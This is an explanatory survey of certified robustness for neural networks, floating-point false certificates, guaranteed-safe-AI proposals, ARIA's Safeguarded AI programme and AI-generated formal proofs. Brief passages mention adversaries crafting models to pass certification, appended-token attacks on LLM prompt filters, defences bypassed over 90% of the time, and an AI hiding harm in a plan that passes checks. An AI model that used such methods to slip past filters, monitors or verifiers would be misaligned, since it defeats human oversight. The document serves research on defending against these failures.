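Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues' best results are among the strongest for Lipschitz networks. The table compares them with undefended classifiers, which reach about 99% on CIFAR-10. The undefended ImageNet figure comes from the classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). All accuracies are percentages.

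| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7 | 92.7 | about 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8 | 92.7 | about 99 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4 | 41.0 | 88.6 |

Smoothing does better on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues used a large pretrained classifier and certified 71% of their test images at a radius of 0.5. But each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

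The radii use pixel values from 0 to 1, and they are smaller than they may appear. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a single grey level, an invisible change, shifts all 3,072 values by 1/255 and moves the image a distance of √3,072/255 ≈ 0.22. That exceeds the smaller radius in the table. The same change moves a 224-by-224 color photograph by 1.5, more than the largest ImageNet radius. The certificate is still informative because it covers the worst direction, and brightening is usually harmless. But it guarantees nothing about ordinary changes such as a new camera angle.

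### Stable and wrong

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. Brau and colleagues point out that when a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate can guarantee that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood of that input.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem in research because the test images have known labels, but a deployed model receives inputs without labels. Cullen and colleagues stress that an image someone has already tampered with can also receive a certificate, so a certificate is no evidence that an input is genuine. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can also learn from the radii.

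*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the research by arguing that stability under small changes is a minimal requirement in security-critical uses, and that only proofs can end the cycle of defences and attacks. The two positions are compatible. A medical classifier is unfit for use if an invisible change to its input flips the diagnosis, and it may be unfit for many other reasons even if no such change does.

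### False certificates

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but both the network and the program that certifies it round their numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that an exact verifier had declared safe although the network classified a nearby image differently. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unmodified models as well. Their attacks on a network trained on MNIST succeeded up to 15% of the time when ordinary software measured the size of the change to the input, and less often under a stricter measurement.

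The proof behind smoothing can itself fail under floating-point rounding. It relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily, so that the votes for one give information about the other. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that after rounding, the two sets of copies may barely overlap when the input has thousands of values. They constructed a classifier for which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. For another classifier they constructed, smoothing certified a radius of 3 around each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each had a counterexample within a distance of 1.

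These classifiers were constructed deliberately. Voráček and Hein also devised a sound version of smoothing that takes almost no extra computation for images, and on the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the original version. The main danger is therefore a dishonest supplier who designs a model to pass a certification test.

A programming error can also make a certificate false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program for Lipschitz certificates. For a model they altered to expose a bug, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13% of the test images could have been stable. The theorem was correct, but the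 program computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small.

They also found a flaw in the program's design. It used a method that approaches the true value from below to estimate how much each layer can stretch its input. Since the radius is the margin divided by the constant, an estimate of the constant 10% too low makes the radius 11% too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that bounds the constant from above using exact fractions, and proved the new program itself correct with Dafny, a tool for verifying software.

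### Certifying the deployed network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a certifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the network that runs on a particular machine, because the order of additions may vary from run to run. In Norton's terms, the real-number network is an idealization of the deployed one.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, to show that the gap between a theoretical network and its execution on a machine can matter. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They tested eight well-known verifiers, and each missed the hidden behavior in at least two of the networks. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because it would only describe the theoretical network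 more accurately. They expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can make a network's outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a bound on the rounding error at every input within the radius. A prediction gets a certificate only if its margin exceeds the combined change that the input perturbation and rounding could cause. A developer can tighten the rounding bound before release by running the model at higher precision and measuring its rounding errors. The table gives the percentage of test images that received a certificate,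 whether or not the prediction was correct.

| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (handwritten characters) | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Murray attributes the difference mainly to the ratio of the input vector's length to the radius, which is 35 for EMNIST-ByClass and 207 for CIFAR-10. Large inputs produce large rounding errors, and on CIFAR-10 these errors are comparable to the change that the certificate is meant to cover. Network size does not explain the difference, because both networks had the same architecture.

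Before making this repair, Murray searched for false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' verified program. For three normally trained models, the search found no counterexamples to the certificates of any test images at the usual radii. Rounding did produce false certificates, but at radii of about two millionths or less. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted 24 certificates on the MNIST model and 370 on the CIFAR-10 model, although both models stayed about as accurate as before. Rounding is a minor problem for developers certifying models that nobody has altered in this way, but a serious one for regulators, because someone else may have altered the models they certify.

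Murray's method covers fairly small, fully connected networks that follow standard rounding rules. It certifies nothing at 16-bit precision, a severe limitation because developers often run large models at that precision or lower. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt also uses reduced precision in training, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

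Other theorems seem to show that robust classifiers cannot exist. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies even a small share of the inner sphere, a typical point on that sphere is close to a misclassified point.

This is because in many dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies near any equator. With radius 1 and 500 dimensions, the typical distance from an equator is 1/√500, or 0.045, so a cap containing 1% of the sphere begins about 0.10 from the equator. If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.21, still less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained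 came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

This result links robustness to accuracy but does not make adversarial examples inevitable. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no errors and is robust up to a distance of 0.15. The geometric argument also requires data spread over all 500 dimensions.

Ali Shafahi and colleagues removed the spheres in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). They considered inputs in the cube [0,1]^d and any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. The share of that class which the classifier gets wrong, or for which an adversarial example exists within distance ε, is at least

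1 − U·e^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. The dimension d does not appear, although distances in the cube grow with d.

The bound depends heavily on U. With U = 1, which means an even spread over the cube, and ε = 1.25, the formula gives 99.9%. At least nine of the ten MNIST digits meet the condition on the cube, so certified accuracy at that radius could not be much above 10%. The measured value is 92.0%, so images of digits must be far more concentrated than that. If each of the 784 pixels varied over only half of its range, U would be 2^784 and the bound would be vacuous for any ε below about 13. Shafahi and colleagues recognized that U could be enormous for real images. In their tests, enlarging the MNIST images, which adds dimensions but no content, did not make classifiers noticeably easier to fool.

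### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each equal to a tiny multiple of the label plus random noise.

The average of 10,000 weak features, each with mean ±0.03 and standard deviation 1, has mean ±0.03 and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. But an attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the mean of each weak feature, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature still gets 95% under this attack. The theorem implies that any classifier with ordinary error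 δ in this example has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% under attack.

The mechanism occurs in real networks. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people and matched only imperceptible features. The networks classified ordinary test images well above chance, so those features carry information about the correct labels.

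A classifier of photographs may not have to trade accuracy for robustness. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. These distances were more than twice the size of the usual attacks, so a perfectly accurate classifier could also be robust on these images. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* likewise argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and the ability to certify it.

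Experiments with more data support this view. When Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the training set of a CIFAR-10 model with 256 million parameters, its ordinary accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, more data could not raise both ordinary and robust accuracy above the limit, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. The lower accuracy of today's robust models is therefore at least partly due to limited data and training.

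Closing the gap with more data may take an impractical amount of computation. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also cite a forecast for adversarial training, which gives no certificates. The best such model reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10^21 operations. Reaching the predicted ceiling of about 90% would take on the order of 10^30 operations.

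### Whether robustness needs many parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that smoothness requires size. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs have d dimensions and length about 1, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting the labels at all takes roughly p = n parameters, which leaves a constant of at least √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10 images. A smooth fit, with a constant near 1, requires p = nd.

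The theorem assumes that the inputs have a geometric property of high-dimensional spheres, that the labels contain noise and that the weights are not extremely large. It does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 training images × 3,072 input dimensions, or about 154 million. Images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the real threshold could be much lower.

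Hu and colleagues' results fit the direction of the theorem but do not test its threshold. On part of ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when they made their networks four times as wide. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the parameters from 64 million to 256 million raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a small dataset. The decline shows that a large network is not sufficient for robustness, though it may be necessary.

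### Certificates in practice

Certificates have changed how researchers evaluate defences, because no future attack within the stated distance can reduce accuracy below a sound certified figure. They also led to new layers and training methods that enforce large margins. Brau and colleagues describe uses of Lipschitz networks outside robustness, such as simulating audio circuits with a guarantee that the calculation converges and limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person's data.

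Certified robustness is harder to justify in ordinary image classification. A developer who wanted LipNeXt's certificates on ImageNet would lose more than 30 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a small network that does a narrow task where errors have serious consequences, such as the aircraft system that Katz and colleagues studied, but probably not for a photo search engine.

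Lipschitz certificates fail for large language models because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose each token is a single number, and attention scores a pair of tokens by their product. With tokens 0 and 100, the first token scores 0 against both, so its output is their average, 50. If the first token changes to 0.01, its scores become about 0 and 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the output rises to 73. With larger tokens, the ratio of output change to input change can be as large as we like. Researchers have designed versions of attention without this problem, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

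Text also needs a different measure of distance, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified small text classifiers against inserting, deleting or replacing characters. On a collection of news articles, they certified about 39% of the predictions as correct under any one edit and 14% under any two. These guarantees don't extend to an attacker who writes a prompt from scratch, since that attacker isn't limited to a few edits.

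A certificate can still cover a filter placed in front of a language model. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed running the filter on a prompt and on every version of it with up to, say, 20 tokens removed from the end, and rejecting the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful prompt, one of the 21 versions checked is the harmful prompt without the added tokens, so this procedure rejects the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that prompt on its own.

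This proof needs no assumption about the network's internals, and rounding does not affect it if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. But it covers only additions of limited length to prompts that the filter already recognizes. It does not cover attackers who rephrase the request, or language models that behave badly in response to an ordinary prompt. Language models still depend on defences without proofs against unrestricted attacks. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

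## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

A robustness certificate covers small changes to a single input. Some researchers want proofs of much broader claims, for example that an AI system running a power grid will not cause a blackout. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals a name and a common structure.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

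"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as having three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model is needed because whether an action hurts someone depends on what happens after the output. Without one, a verifier can only check how outputs depend on inputs, as a robustness certificate does.

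Suppose an AI controller heats a tank that must stay below 80 °C. The world model makes three assumptions: the tank warms by at most 2 °C a minute when the heater is on, it doesn't warm when the heater is off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C. The controller acts once a minute, and the verifier checks that it turns the heater off whenever the reading is 77 °C or more. If the reading is below 77 °C, the true temperature is below 77.5 °C, so a minute later it is below 79.5 °C. If the reading is 77 °C or more, the heater is off and the tank gets no warmer. A tank that starts below 80 °C therefore stays below 80 °C forever.

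This proof works for any controller that passes the check, even a neural network that nobody understands. But suppose someone installs a stronger heater that warms the tank by 3 °C a minute. The thermometer can read 76.9 °C when the tank is at 77.4 °C, so the heater stays on and the tank reaches 80.4 °C. If the thermometer falls out of the tank, it measures the air in the room, and the controller may never turn the heater off. The theorem remains true in both cases because it is about the model.

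A mistake in the specification can do as much damage. If the specification limits the thermometer's reading instead of the tank's temperature, a controller could satisfy it by cooling the thermometer.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for applying a proof about a model to the world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps in the model holds in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and there is one step a minute, this lower bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. The value of ε has to come from measurement or judgement because it can't be proved within the model.

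### The stronger claims

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, whereas a hostile one would probably find any weakness that no proof rules out.

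These proposals call for software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only such software. DNA synthesis machines, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and the proofs. Nobody would have to understand the proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark mentions a proof checker written in only 350 lines of Python.

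Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this software to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would extract them as code. Tegmark's example is a small recurrent network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. But addition has a short algorithm, and nobody knows whether most of what a language model has learned could be written as code that a verifier can handle.

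As with the tank, a proof that an action is impossible applies only to the model, and a real machine can still take that action if the model leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Whether the difficulty only moves

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that these proposals shift the problem rather than solve it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking which harms are likely and what would prevent them. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses proofs about model weights, because even a few billion parameters are far too many for verification tools.

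*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers related objections that Andrew Dickson made in 2024. He notes that engineers verified that the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

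The defenders reply that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. In the tank example, assuming a rise of "at most 5 °C a minute" covers both heaters, and the proof still works if the controller turns the heater off at 74 °C, though the tank then stays cooler. If the model also allows for a heater that stays on after the controller has turned it off, no controller can be proved safe. A more cautious model covers more of what could go wrong but permits less useful behavior.

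The same trade-off appears in the dispute over DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says proving synthesized DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defenders propose a narrower check, on whether any protein that a virus's DNA encodes could help the virus enter a human cell. They acknowledge this check would also block some helpful gene therapies. The narrower check would make the proof much easier, but a virus that destroys wheat would pass it.

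They also recommend a monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. The monitor would detect a tank that warms by 3 °C in a minute, though it could miss a slow drift in a thermometer's readings. To stop an AI from hiding something harmful in a plan that passes every check, they suggest requiring a proof that the plan is the only solution. The AI could then only give that plan or decline to answer.

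Dickson's complaint that advocates promise certainty applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro than to Dalrymple and colleagues, who grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited (3) | No model needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
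| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize (3) | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1% would count as a guarantee on this scale. But a high rating for one component cannot make up for a low rating for another, since a flawless proof about a bad model of the tank does not show that the real tank is safe.

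Dalrymple and colleagues compare their programme with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for quantitative models but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers rely on estimates, safety margins and inspections, and Dickson does not object to estimates.

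The defenders' best point is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets other people inspect them. Engineers need tests as well as a formal model, because a test on the real tank uses the real heater and thermometer and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to put in the model.

The two sides disagree less about scope than they appear to. The defenders do not recommend their approach for chatbots, because they see no workable way to formally specify safe conversation. They intend it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

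### Results of the British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million, in a programme that Dalrymple designed and at first directed. The original 2024 plan was to show AI controlling real systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme because general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. In the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million for that work into software tools for modelling and proof, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely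 than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

The results that ARIA highlights are preliminary. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the processes mathematically and identified promising applications. This is far from an AI system running a supply chain under a proven guarantee, though the programme continues until the end of 2027.

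Cybersecurity is a more promising target because verified software already has a track record there. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Compact proofs are much less ambitious. They concern only what a network computes, so they need no model of the outside world. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then asked how much accuracy they could prove and how much computation each proof would take.

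A proof that uses no understanding of the model runs it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. To find a proof that takes less computation, Gross and colleagues first worked out the model's mechanism. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The model therefore attends almost entirely to the largest number and copies what it attends to.

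The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. In the sequence (3, 17, 50, 20), the final number has a special role because the model answers from that position. If the model is right on sequences such as (3, 3, 50, 20) and (17, 17, 50, 20), which repeat one of the small numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence, which mixes them. The proof therefore has to consider only the largest number, the final number and one other, which gives at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. Position hardly affects the models, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening the guarantee much.

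The next shortcut works because the model's attention to a number grows with the number's size. A number 10 below the largest gets only about four millionths of the largest number's weight, so it hardly matters what the model copies from it. The proof therefore assumes whichever such numbers would do the most harm, instead of checking them one by one. That leaves only the largest and final numbers to check, in at most 64² = 4,096 combinations.

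| Proof | Combinations of numbers | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 64⁴ | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the weighted average | up to 64³ | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the growth of attention | up to 64² | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give lower figures because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, if two terms depend on the same number, a proof that minimizes them separately may set that number to 3 in one term and 60 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving most of that number's effect into a single term. Without this step, the shortest proof in the table would guarantee only 34.9%.

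Even the 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong, while the real models fail on about 13,000. The bound also doesn't identify which sequences they fail on. A bound on average accuracy is not enough for safety if an attacker can choose the input.

Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that more closely fitted the simple description of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a network, and Wu and colleagues used them this way on networks that multiply group elements.

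### Errors without structure

No explanation of a trained network is complete. Gross and colleagues described the main pattern in each weight matrix, but this left small, irregular remainders. A proof must either compute the combined effect of these remainders or assume the worst case.

Worst-case error grows much faster than typical error. If 32 small errors all have the same sign, their sum is √32, or about 5.7, times as large as it would typically be with random signs. Computing the attention scores means multiplying four matrices together, and those three multiplications raise the ratio to about 180. At a width of 10,000 instead of 32, the same rough calculation gives a ratio of a million.

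When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the limit they could prove on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the short proof was meant to avoid that calculation. They suspect that the cancellation often has no short, understandable explanation. As one alternative, they suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but that would give up the guarantee.

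### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the cost of expert labor limited formal verification to a few small systems. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced many machine-checked proofs about mathematics and software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal also took part in this work.

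Choosing what to prove was unusually easy because the libraries already had tests. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a project that runs programs on generated inputs to try to make them crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs do not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas the tests covered only the inputs someone had tried. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

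But a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof of that. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. Claude's proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they still depend on a model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

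Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Dickson had argued that AI would help with proving but that many of the greatest difficulties arise before that stage. The OSS-Fuzz work shows that AI can also do some of the specifying, at least where engineers have already written down what should not happen. But if an AI writes the program, the model and the specification, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and the proof will not reveal it.

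Making proofs easier to produce will not by itself extend the compact-proof method to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 sequences of just ten tokens, too many to check individually, however little compute each check takes. A shorter proof needs a reason why the leftover errors cancel, and an AI prover can find that reason only if it exists.

AI provers could be more useful for closing the gap between a network's mathematical definition and how it runs on a chip, which has produced false robustness certificates. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists a company that is formalizing the low-level language of Nvidia's chips to prove that programs for them are correct. Such a proof would show that the chip computes the network as specified, but not that the network behaves well.

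Nobody has formally defined what it means for a language model not to deceive its users, so an AI prover has no theorem about deception to prove. But Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify. So for now, alignment researchers can expect more from proofs about the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that control access to its weights, than from proofs about the model itself.
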